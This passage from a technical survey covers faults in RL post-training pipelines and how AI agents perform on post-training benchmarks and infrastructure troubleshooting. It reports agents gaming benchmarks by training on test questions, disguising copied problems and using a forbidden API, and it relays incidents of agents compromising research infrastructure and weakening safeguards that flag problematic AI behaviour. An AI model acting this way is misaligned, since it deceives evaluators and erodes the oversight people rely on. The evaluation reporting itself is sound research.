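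Sharing GPUs adds the risk that the sampler will resume with old weights. When the sampler and trainer take turns on the same GPUs, vLLM can "sleep" to free memory. At sleep level 1 it keeps a copy of its weights in CPU memory, and at level 2 it discards them. xxrjun (2025) moved TRL to level 2 in *Switch to sleep level=2 and split wake-ups in GRPO and RLOO trainers*, on the grounds that GRPO changes the model after every step anyway. The change probably also makes a missed update easier to notice, because a sampler that wakes with no valid weights should produce gibberish, while one that wakes with its old weights produces fluent text.

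When there are several samplers, one can miss a weight update that the others load. Its rollouts then come from an older policy, and if it generates only an eighth of the batch, the average statistics barely change. ThunderSync guards against this by requiring every sampler to confirm the new version before the next update begins. Weight versions can also mix within one model. Hugging Face describes an optional mode in the library open-instruct that sends tensors one at a time while generation continues, so a single token can pass through some layers with new weights and others with old ones.

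### Two faults in vLLM

Hao and colleagues describe a fault that froze asynchronous runs. In some large deployments, several vLLM engines must run each forward pass together. If the trainer requested a pause just after one engine had begun a pass, that engine waited for another engine to join. The other engine had already moved on to the weight update and was waiting for the first. The run hung without producing any wrong numbers to inspect.

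This happened because vLLM recorded the pause in the program that receives requests, while separate processes coordinated the forward passes. The fix moved the pause into those processes and split it into two phases. In the first, each engine stops scheduling new work but still joins any forward pass that another engine has started. In the second, the engines stop together once all have confirmed that they are ready. The PRIME-RL framework team then tested the new interface with GLM-5.1 on 32 machines of eight GPUs each, and training ran stably for more than 100 steps.

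*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes a second, silent fault. After the PipelineRL team moved to a rewritten version of vLLM, the clipping rate, KL divergence, entropy and reward all drifted away from those of an earlier run. The new version returned log-probabilities from before the temperature adjustment, but the trainer needed them from after it. Changing one setting brought the average importance ratio back to almost exactly 1, but the training curves still didn't match.

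Prefix caching was one of the remaining possible causes. It saves time by reusing the attention cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. If the software doesn't clear this cache after a weight update, a new rollout can start from intermediate results computed with old weights. PipelineRL also chooses to keep the cache of a rollout in progress, but that cache disappears when the rollout ends, whereas a cached system prompt can survive many updates if requests keep using it.

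The team turned off prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling, made weight updates work as they had in the old version, and computed the final layer in 32-bit precision. The curves then matched. Because the team made several changes, the article doesn't establish how much the old prefixes contributed to the problem. It reports that in the faulty run, the sampler lagged further behind the trainer later in training, and that the lag shrank after the changes.

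At first, the team suspected that the training objective needed a correction for off-policy data. Adding one might have improved the curves without fixing the wrong numbers the sampler was returning. The team could tell that something was still wrong because they had a trusted earlier run to compare against, as in the reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code.

### Retokenization

Even when the sampler has the right weights, the trainer can learn from tokens the sampler didn't generate. This happens most easily with agents, because the program that runs the agent (its *harness*) usually stores the conversation as text. The trainer then has to tokenize that text again, and the same text can correspond to several token sequences.

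Suppose the policy writes "unclear" as two tokens, "un" and "clear", but the tokenizer later encodes the stored word as one token. The trainer then computes the probability of a token the policy never chose. If the rollout failed, the update makes that token less likely instead of the two the policy chose. A harness can also reformat a tool call, remove earlier reasoning or shorten the history, so that later tokens appear to follow text the policy never saw.

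*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in a commercial coding agent and adds another. Such an agent also calls the model in the background to summarize its history or update its memory, and in a simple log those calls look like part of the rollout. According to the paper, neither the token errors nor the background calls show up in reward curves.

As evidence, the team computed one gradient using only the tokens it could prove the policy had sampled, and another using the full responses. The cosine similarity between them was 0.076, which means they were nearly at right angles, and the second gradient was 2.78 times as long. If the first gradient is correct, a small step along the second raises the expected reward only 7.6% as much as a step of the same length along the first. The reward curve could therefore keep rising, but more slowly. The team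 did not train a model with each gradient, so the measurement doesn't show how much worse the second would make the final model.

The fix is to record tokens when the sampler produces them. In Li and colleagues' system, the trainer's side tokenizes each prompt, sends the token IDs to the sampler, and stores the token IDs and log-probabilities that come back. When the harness resends the conversation, the system compares it with the record. If every token matches, training proceeds normally. If the first mismatch is in the latest response, the system excludes that response from the loss. If it is earlier, the system starts a new branch of the conversation and keeps both branches. The system also clears the sampler's caches after every weight sync.

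Other frameworks use similar methods. rLLM places a gateway between the agent and the model to record token IDs and log-probabilities. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for three existing coding harnesses and excludes any text it cannot match to the record. The correlation between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities stayed above 0.99. With OpenHands, one of the three harnesses, the model's score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

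### Symptom, measurement and check

If a sampler never receives new weights, the training reward stays flat because the starting model writes every rollout, but a saved checkpoint may score higher when tested separately. This pattern is fairly distinctive, but partial failures are harder to recognise. A few outdated layers, or one outdated sampler out of eight, can look like a high learning rate or ordinary numerical mismatch. Retokenization may show up only as slow learning.

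The most useful measurement is again the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities, grouped by sampler and by weight version. In a healthy asynchronous run, the difference starts at the level of rounding error, grows with staleness and stays fairly steady once staleness does. If it keeps growing after every update, the sampler is probably not loading the new weights. The version number alone can't rule this out, since it may record what the trainer sent and not what the sampler loaded. The ratio between the trainer's new and recomputed old probabilities can't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't include the sampler's probabilities.

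To test the weight copy on its own, an engineer can start the sampler and the trainer from different checkpoints, as vLLM's example script *rlhf async new apis* does. After one transfer, the sampler's log-probabilities on a fixed set of texts should match those of a fresh sampler that loaded the trainer's checkpoint from disk. If they don't, comparing the tensors one by one will find any that are missing, misnamed or in the wrong format. Sending some of the texts before the transfer and again afterwards also tests whether the sampler is still using cache entries from the old weights.

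Starting with clearly different weights matters because a single update changes very little. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, while an Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ moves a weight by roughly $10^{-6}$. Only about 1 in 120 such weights changes after rounding to BF16, so an engineer who prints a few values before and after a normal update may see no change and wrongly conclude that the copy failed.

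To check for retokenization, the engineer can compare the token numbers the sampler produced with the ones the trainer uses. These are integers, so they should match exactly. Du and colleagues also require the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities to agree under the weights that generated the rollout, which separates recording errors from staleness. If the copy, the cache and the tokens all pass, the engineer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline with a staleness limit of zero. If the run then stays healthy, staleness probably caused the decline, although several repeats may be needed to rule out chance.

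## Agents asked to post-train a model from scratch

Researchers found most of the faults described so far by comparing a suspect run with one they trusted. An agent that has to build its own training pipeline starts without a trusted run. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a language model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 GPU, with no starter code, training data or suggested settings. The agents could use any training method but almost never chose reinforcement learning.

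### The set-up

The benchmark uses four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The agent trains one of them for one of seven tests. These cover school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python functions (HumanEval), calls to software tools (BFCL), creative writing (part of Arena-Hard) and medical conversations (an easier version of HealthBench). That makes 28 jobs, each costing up to about $30 in GPU time.

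The agent works alone in a command-line program such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. It can search the web, download data and run the target test at any time. It may read the test questions, but it may not train on them, change the scoring code or fine-tune any other model. A second AI agent then reads the code, and any run it judges to be cheating gets the base model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. Each test's weight is

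$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the four base models on test $i$ and $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the average score of the instruction-following versions that their developers released. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the overall score, whether the gap is 27.5 points, as on AIME, or 83.5, as on BFCL. The base models score 7.5% overall and the official versions 51.1%. An agent's position between those two figures is therefore the average share of the gap that it closed.

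### The first results

In the first results, which Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored highest, at 23.2%. That is 36% of the way from the base models' score to the official models' score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%. The standard deviations across three runs were between 1.1 and 2.4 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

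| Test | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models | Points Opus 4.6 added to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 5.6 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 1.3 |
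| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.6 |
| Overall | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | |

About 60% of Opus 4.6's gain came from two tests, BFCL and GPQA. In BFCL, the model has to write a tool call in exactly the right form. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 25%. The base models scored far below 25% on GPQA because they often failed to answer in the required format, and training brought them up to roughly the level of guessing.

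The third column shows how much the base models could already do. When Rank and colleagues retested them with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the chat format, the overall score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% with no training. On the six tests other than BFCL, the models that Opus 4.6 trained did about as well as these untrained ones. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but think further progress will probably take reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models or new methods.

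In three cases, an agent's model beat the official version on a benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version. Other runs brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, compared with 84% for the official version, and Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31%. These are strong results for ten hours on one GPU, but the agents trained each model for a single test, while the official models have to do many things well.

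The scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 7.7% in the open-source program OpenCode, barely above the base models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode.

### How one agent spent its ten hours

Rank and colleagues include a shortened log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The agent first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test problems, and started SFT on 203,178 examples.

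After 5 hours and 43 minutes, this run had completed 38% of its steps, and the progress bar estimated another nine hours. A time limit on the command then stopped it. The agent lost more than half its time budget, though the progress bar would have shown within minutes that the run was too long. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run.

The trained model then failed to load in vLLM because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and so needs a file describing how to process them, which it downloaded from the base model. The model solved 28.7% of the problems. One more run, with 30,000 examples, raised this to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

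Both problems in this log were visible, one as a timeout and the other as an error message naming the missing file. The agent dealt with each quickly once it appeared.

### The methods agents chose

Rank and colleagues read the training scripts from every run. All the agents used SFT as their main method, usually through ready-made trainers in Hugging Face's libraries. None used PPO. One agent tried direct preference optimization once, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without generating new answers.

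The only reinforcement learning method the agents used was GRPO, and only Claude models used it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its jobs, on maths, science and programming tests with answers that a program can check. Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of its jobs, all on maths tests. In every case the agent ran GRPO after a round of SFT, and the reward was a simple check of the final answer.

The agents revised their SFT instead of switching to other methods. Many folders contained successive versions of a training script, up to a tenth in one case, with different data, formatting or learning rates. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions per job.

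Sonnet 4.6's results don't show whether GRPO helped. It scored highest of any agent on HumanEval, at 42.4%, but only 25.7% on GSM8K, where GPT-5.2 reached 55.9% with SFT alone. Sonnet 4.6 ran each job only once, and the averages combine jobs with and without GRPO.

### Cheating

A model that has memorised the test gets a high score even if its training code works badly. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of suspected contamination across five agents. In the most direct case, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Other agents copied test questions into scripts that supposedly generated new examples. Opus 4.6 once disguised copied programming problems by adding a suffix to the function names.

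Some cases are less clear-cut. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. It also used a public dataset that happens to contain problems derived from HumanEval. Studying a model's errors is good engineering when they come from a separate development set, but here the agent had only the final test to study, unless it set aside data of its own.

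Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs, and eight of the 12 concerned HumanEval. Since a flagged run gets the base model's score, Opus 4.6's HumanEval average of 24.7% may partly reflect these penalties rather than weak training. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and cheating because the best agent was also flagged most often. That evidence is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags.

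The agents' best-known result, a model that scored 89% on BFCL, should also be treated with some caution. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which trained that model, repeatedly used BFCL's test questions as training data with three of the four base models, because the questions are labeled "train" in the public copy. The 89% run presumably passed the check, or it would have received the base score, but the judge can make mistakes.

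Two of the violations followed failed debugging. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's API. It then spent several hours on models that produced garbled text, and at about hour seven it used the API anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of its context by then. Kimi K2.5's trained models also produced only garbled text, and it eventually submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B, explaining why in a comment. Garbled text after SFT often comes from a fault in the formatting, the learning rate or the way the code saves the model, none of which better data would fix. In both cases the agent tried to work around the fault without diagnosing it.

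### Later scores

In the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%. In July the benchmark's team released version 1.1, which has stronger protection against cheating, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those from March. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists four official results for version 1.1: 27.23 for GPT-5.5, 28.56 for Claude Opus 4.7, 31.96 for Kimi K3 and 33.84 for Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 score is 60% of the way from the base models' score to that of the official post-trained models, and somewhat above the range that Rank and colleagues thought formatting alone could reach. By September the team had written rules for version 1.2 on how a judge should check agents' use of APIs.

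Gao and colleagues also ran several models in a setup that differs from the official one. They used a less powerful GPU, but gave the agents extra instructions and downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published runs. GPT-5.4 scored 26.21, six points more than in the March results, even though it ran at a lower reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 scored 27.80, close to its official result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 36.36.

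Part of DeepSeek's lead may come from having a larger model write or improve the training answers, which it did in ten of its runs, mostly for the writing and medical tests. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, and GLM-5.2 did it twice. The rules allow it as long as the larger model runs locally, and real teams do it too, but it is much simpler than getting a model to improve from its own attempts.

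A third set of figures comes from PostTrainBench-Lite, which OpenAI introduced in the system card for GPT-5.6. It has 12 jobs, which combine the two Qwen models and SmolLM3-3B with AIME, BFCL, GSM8K and HumanEval, and a limit of five hours. The score for each job is the share of the gap that the agent closed:

$$r=\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{s^{\text{trained}}-s^{\text{base}}}{s^{\text{official}}-s^{\text{base}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

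If the base model scores 20% on a test and the official one 80%, a trained model that scores 50% gets half a point. GPT-5.5's result of 52.96 in Gao and colleagues' runs therefore means it closed, on average, about half of the gap between the base and official models, not that the models it trained answered half of the questions correctly. The same agent can have a Lite score of 53 and a full score of 28.

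### Recurring errors and RSI-Dojo

To teach smaller models to do this work, Gao and colleagues built RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 training jobs made from published datasets, and recorded stronger agents attempting them. The recordings also show the most common failures.

Agents often got the end-of-sequence setting wrong, a setting that also caused trouble in the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work. If the agent keeps the base model's setting, the trained model may answer correctly and then keep writing. GPT-5.4 often made this mistake. It also tended to run many small experiments, such as training an adapter on a few hundred examples, and only 19% of its training iterations improved on its best result so far.

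The team added instructions aimed at the common errors and compared 100 recordings made without them with 100 made with them.

| Problem, in 100 recordings | Without the extra instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model does not stop properly | 23 | 14 |
| More than 90% of the training data is synthetic | 22 | 18 |
| Too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| No final model submitted | 4 | 0 |

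The instructions nearly eliminated two of the problems, both of which an agent can avoid by following a simple rule. The end-of-sequence fault still occurred in 14 recordings, even though the instructions told agents to check special tokens. An agent can count its training examples before it starts, but to catch this fault it has to know what a correct configuration looks like or read some of the model's answers and notice that they continue past where they should end.

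Gao and colleagues then discarded recordings in which the agent cheated, showed any of the bad habits they had identified, or produced no measurable improvement. They fine-tuned two open models on the remaining 324 recordings and tested the models on PostTrainBench without the extra instructions.

| Measure on PostTrainBench | Qwen3.5-9B, before | After | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
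| Overall score | 7.72 | 16.46 | 13.08 | 29.95 |
| Jobs with at least one completed training run | 10 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 15 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Jobs where the final model beat the base model | 1 of 28 | 15 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Iterations that improved the result | 2 of 13 | 29 of 247 | 17 of 68 | 61 of 175 |

The smaller model became much better at getting training runs to finish, but the share of its iterations that helped fell from 15% to 12%. It scored higher mainly because it completed many more runs. For the larger model, the share rose from 25% to 35%, so it also seems to have become better at choosing what to try. It scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 in the same set-up, although GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still wasted fewer iterations.

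How the team filtered the recordings made a large difference. On the Lite version, the larger model scored 26.13 after training on recordings selected only for improved results, 30.66 after training on those selected only for lacking bad habits, and 53.29 after training on those that met both conditions. With only 12 jobs, a few lucky runs could account for some of this difference. The result is still plausible, because an agent that tries ten settings at random will sometimes find one that works, and a model that imitates it learns to try settings at random.

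The fine-tuned models mostly learned how to do SFT well. In the successful runs that Gao and colleagues describe, the early gains came from updating all the weights, setting the end-of-sequence token correctly and fixing the output format. Later gains came from choosing better data, studying failed answers and continuing at a lower learning rate. The exception was hard maths, where the recorded agents rarely improved, so few examples passed the filter. In the Lite test, the larger model made no progress on AIME with any of the three base models.

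### Agent^2 RL-Bench

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench without running reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *Agent^2 RL-Bench* to make that harder. It has six tasks on three levels. On the first level, the agent trains a model on fixed data with rewards from simple rules. On the second, another model judges the answers. On the third, the model being trained acts in an environment, and the agent must repeatedly collect episodes and train on them. Each run starts in an isolated workspace with a base model, data, instructions and a program that grades submissions. The benchmark records every submission and code change.

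The best result came on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. An agent trained the model with SFT and then with GRPO on fresh episodes, raising its success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%. The May revision of *Agent^2 RL-Bench* gives the starting rate as 4.85%.

For comparison, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) collects published ALFWorld results from researchers' pipelines. Plain GRPO reached about 73% to 83%, depending on model size, and one newer method reached 93.7%. These figures place the agent's work well within the range of competent research code, but they can't be used to rank it because the base models, budgets and test sets differ.

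The agent must have connected the environment, sampler, reward and trainer well enough for the model to learn. How much of the rise required GRPO is unclear, because SFT on good episodes can teach a model the game's commands and the usual order of steps. Scoring the model between the two stages would show how much SFT alone raises the score.

ALFWorld was also the only task on which an agent's best final model came from online reinforcement learning. On the other tasks, the best models came from supervised pipelines. On DeepSearchQA, which tests web research, the best gain was 2.75 points, which Chen and colleagues consider within the noise of the evaluation.

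Improvement on the interactive tasks also ranged from almost nothing to 78 points across agents that used different language models with the same surrounding software. Chen and colleagues first attributed this range to the model, but in their May revision they more carefully describe it as large differences between single runs. The revised description is better because reinforcement learning can fail by bad luck, and a model that fails once might succeed on the next attempt. They conclude in the revision that agents can sometimes engineer online reinforcement learning but rarely do so stably within a fixed budget.

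### Inability or good judgement

An experienced engineer with the same ten hours might also have started with SFT, and for some of the tests might have stopped there. The PostTrainBench scripts therefore don't show that agents cannot do reinforcement learning.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. The base models solve 1.7% of AIME problems, so if every problem were equally hard, 87% of groups of eight would have no right answer. On GSM8K, where the base models score 20.4%, the figure would be only about 16%. When a model fails mainly because it doesn't know the answer format, teaching it the format with a short round of SFT takes far less compute than running GRPO until the model produces the format by chance.

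The time it takes to generate answers also matters. If speed is inversely proportional to model size, Hugging Face's estimate for a larger model implies that a 4-billion-parameter model on one H100 would need about 28 minutes to generate 512 answers of 32,000 tokens. An agent could then generate about 21 such batches in ten hours, with no time left for training. The runs in earlier sections took hundreds of steps, so reinforcement learning with long reasoning on AIME problems was hardly possible. For school maths, with answers of 500 tokens, a batch of 512 would take less than half a minute, and a few hundred steps would fit into an afternoon.

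People with more hardware also find this work difficult when the model has to use tools. The notes in *oss agentic rl reproduction* describe attempts to rerun published recipes. One, on four H100s, raised a model's success on terminal tasks from about 15.5% to 51%. A second, on eight, improved the GRPO baseline from 25.4% to 30.8%, but the new method it was meant to test crashed. In a third, also on eight, the reward kept oscillating, and too many infrastructure bugs ended the attempt. A fourth recipe, whose official version uses 64 H100s, never started because the sandbox service and the training data were missing. An agent with a single GPU is probably right to avoid such a project.

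However, the time budget cannot be the whole explanation, because many agents did not use all of it. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after an average of 1 hour and 39 minutes at high reasoning effort and 53 minutes at medium. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often finished in less than ten, and the team dropped the experiment. An agent with eight hours left and a working SFT model for school maths could have tried GRPO at no risk, since it could still submit the SFT model.

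The choice of SFT also doesn't look like the result of a calculation. Agents that had weighed the time and compute required should have treated GSM8K differently from AIME, and only the Claude models did. Even Opus 4.5 wasn't estimating carefully in one run, where it started a 15-hour job with a ten-hour limit. Writing the code is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because TRL, the library that many of the agents used for SFT, also has a GRPO trainer, and a reward function for school maths needs only a few lines. Rank and colleagues say that agents treat the choice of method as largely settled, and note that examples of SFT are very common on the internet. Habit seems the most likely explanation for the agents' first choice. SFT was often a good choice, but they kept to it even when they had time to try something else.

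A cheap experiment could test whether the agents would have done better with GRPO. It would start with a model that an agent has already trained with SFT on GSM8K, then train one copy with GRPO for five hours and another with more SFT for five hours. An engineer and an agent would each set up a pair of runs, and at $3 an hour for an H100, each pair would cost about $30. If GRPO clearly won in the engineer's runs, the agents had missed an opportunity. If it didn't also win in the agent's runs, the agent would have a problem with the engineering itself, and the ALFWorld results suggest that this would vary greatly between agents.

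For now, a high PostTrainBench score is good evidence that an agent can find data, run SFT and recover from crashes. SFT has no importance ratios, no sampler that needs new weights after each update and no stale rollouts, so an agent that uses only SFT won't encounter most of the faults in the five technical cases. The main exception is the end-of-sequence setting, which agents often got wrong even when instructed to check it.

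## Agents troubleshooting research infrastructure

Engineers often inherit a training pipeline that worked last week and have to find out why it has stopped or why its results look odd. OpenAI has published two accounts of how well agents do this kind of work inside the company. The tasks are real, but nobody controlled which ones the agents got. Other researchers have planted faults in working code, so their tasks are more artificial, but they know the right answers.

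### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into categories, all of which grew between January and August. Technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the work.

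A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. It estimated how often agents finished a task without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Type of task | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
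| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

Success doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. The gap between the last two rows is larger than either improvement, so the kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length.

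### How OpenAI estimated success

For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged whether other agents' tasks had succeeded. The task lengths are also estimates, since in most cases no person was timed doing the same task. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so rates from the two reports can't be compared.

The September figures also count tasks in which a person stepped in. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. These interventions matter for troubleshooting because one short message can contain the whole diagnosis. If a researcher tells the agent to check whether the sampler has loaded the new weights, the agent only has to confirm the answer and write the fix. The November figures count only unaided successes.

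In September, OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were unclear. The published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The omission probably distorts the results most when faults are silent. An agent might fix a crash but leave the loss function subtly wrong, and nobody would find out that week. The classifier would then either label the outcome unclear, which excludes the task from the statistics, or label it a success because the researcher seemed satisfied.

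Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give agents, as OpenAI acknowledged in November. For example, if agents did only two kinds of work, succeeding at 79% of one and 25% of the other, increasing the easier kind from 10% to 40% of the total would raise the overall rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in the tasks can also lower the rate, because people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder problems. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% surely reflects better models, since several generations came out in that time, but the figures can't show how much.

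### Watching a run and repairing the sampler

Reinforcement learning pipelines involve both kinds of work in the last two rows of the table. Someone has to monitor the reward, the KL divergence and the importance ratios during the run. The sampler is inference software, and many of the faults in earlier sections arose inside it or where it connects to the trainer, including log-probabilities computed before the temperature adjustment, updated weights that never reached the sampler, and a cache that still held results from old weights.

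The 79% and 25% figures do not show that agents notice 79% of the faults in a training run or can repair 25% of them. Most checks on a training run find nothing wrong. If 75 of 100 monitored runs were healthy, an agent that called all of those healthy and caught only 4 of the 25 faulty ones would still be right 79% of the time. A single success rate combines the share of faulty runs an agent catches with the share of healthy runs it wrongly flags, and judging a monitor requires both separately. After detecting a fault, an agent also has to identify it. The monitor that Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested on planted faults was much better at detecting the subtle ones than at naming them.

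The 25% figure probably understates how often an agent could fix a typical sampler fault once it knew the cause. The figure is for writing inference code, and a team that trains with vLLM or SGLang writes little of it. Such a team is more likely to fix a fault by changing a setting or a few lines of the weight-transfer code. A company that serves its own models to a billion people also sets a higher standard for inference code than a research project does. The figure is still a reason to be cautious about letting an agent rewrite the sampler or build a new weight-transfer system alone.

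Neither category covers the loss function, where the faults in GRPO's averaging and in the KL penalty arise. That code is short and easy for an agent to write, but it is hard to recognize when a plausible formula has the wrong gradient. An agent's task completion rate is weak evidence that it can do so.

### Fewer questions to colleagues

OpenAI's September report also contains evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. The number of new posts per day fell during 2026 in one of the main internal chat channels where researchers ask for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also declined at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI employees said that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

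The decline is more impressive because people were doing more work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so questions per experiment must have fallen faster than questions per day. Some of the extra experiments may have been routine, and available compute had also grown a lot. Still, people probably wouldn't have started asking colleagues for help less often if the agents' answers were usually useless.

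People ask for help when they can see that something is wrong, such as a job that won't start, a missing permission or a storage error. They don't post about an incorrectly normalized advantage, because they don't know about it. The help channel therefore measures how well agents deal with visible faults, the kind that Claude Opus 4.5 dealt with quickly in the PostTrainBench log.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), however, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop" (careless output in large quantities). Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

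These complaints matter more as agents do more. By October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. One person can't closely read all the code agents write in that time, and close reading is how people have usually found a swapped sign or a wrong divisor.

Anthropic's report is similar to OpenAI's. In an example relayed by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

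That last step, asking before deploying, is worth keeping because an agent that repairs infrastructure needs permission to change it, and the infrastructure includes the systems that monitor the agents. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. EconoTimes also describes an October incident report from OpenAI, in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. When an alarm stops after a repair, the person reviewing it has to check whether someone fixed the fault or changed the alarm.

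### Tests built from research work

OpenAI also has a controlled test of diagnosis, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, made up of 20 bottlenecks that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The agent gets the code and records of the affected run and has to explain the cause of a problem such as a strange training metric or an unexpected drop in performance. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists this test as one of four for AI self-improvement. The others use machine learning competitions, the replication of research papers, and code changes by OpenAI staff.

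The models that OpenAI tested in 2025 solved fewer than one in ten of these problems, but those scores are out of date because several generations of models have come out since. The low scores are also consistent with the help channel becoming quieter. The test includes only problems that held up experts for a day or more, which excludes nearly everything that people used to ask about in the channel. It also excludes faults that nobody ever found. With only 20 problems, each one is worth five points, so a small difference in score between two models means little.

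Two other well-known evaluations include reinforcement learning, but they test whether an agent can get something to learn, which is closer to PostTrainBench than to troubleshooting. RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published in 2024, has seven research tasks. In one, the agent has to turn the smallest GPT-2 into a chatbot by reinforcement learning. A larger model then compares the chatbot's answers with those of the original GPT-2 and of a version fine-tuned on example conversations. Across all seven tasks, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. The agents made quick progress and then stalled, as one would expect from someone who tries many settings without finding out why the last one failed. These results are two years old, so they don't show what current agents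 can do in eight hours.

Anthropic's 2025 system cards describe a task in which Claude trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow movement commands. In one version, Claude also had to write the reward function. This is real reinforcement learning, and a badly scaled reward would ruin the training. But the policy is a small network that outputs joint movements, so there is no tokenizer, no reference model and no separate sampler with its own arithmetic. An agent could do very well on this task without encountering most of the faults that affect reinforcement learning for language models.

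### Planting bugs in working repositories

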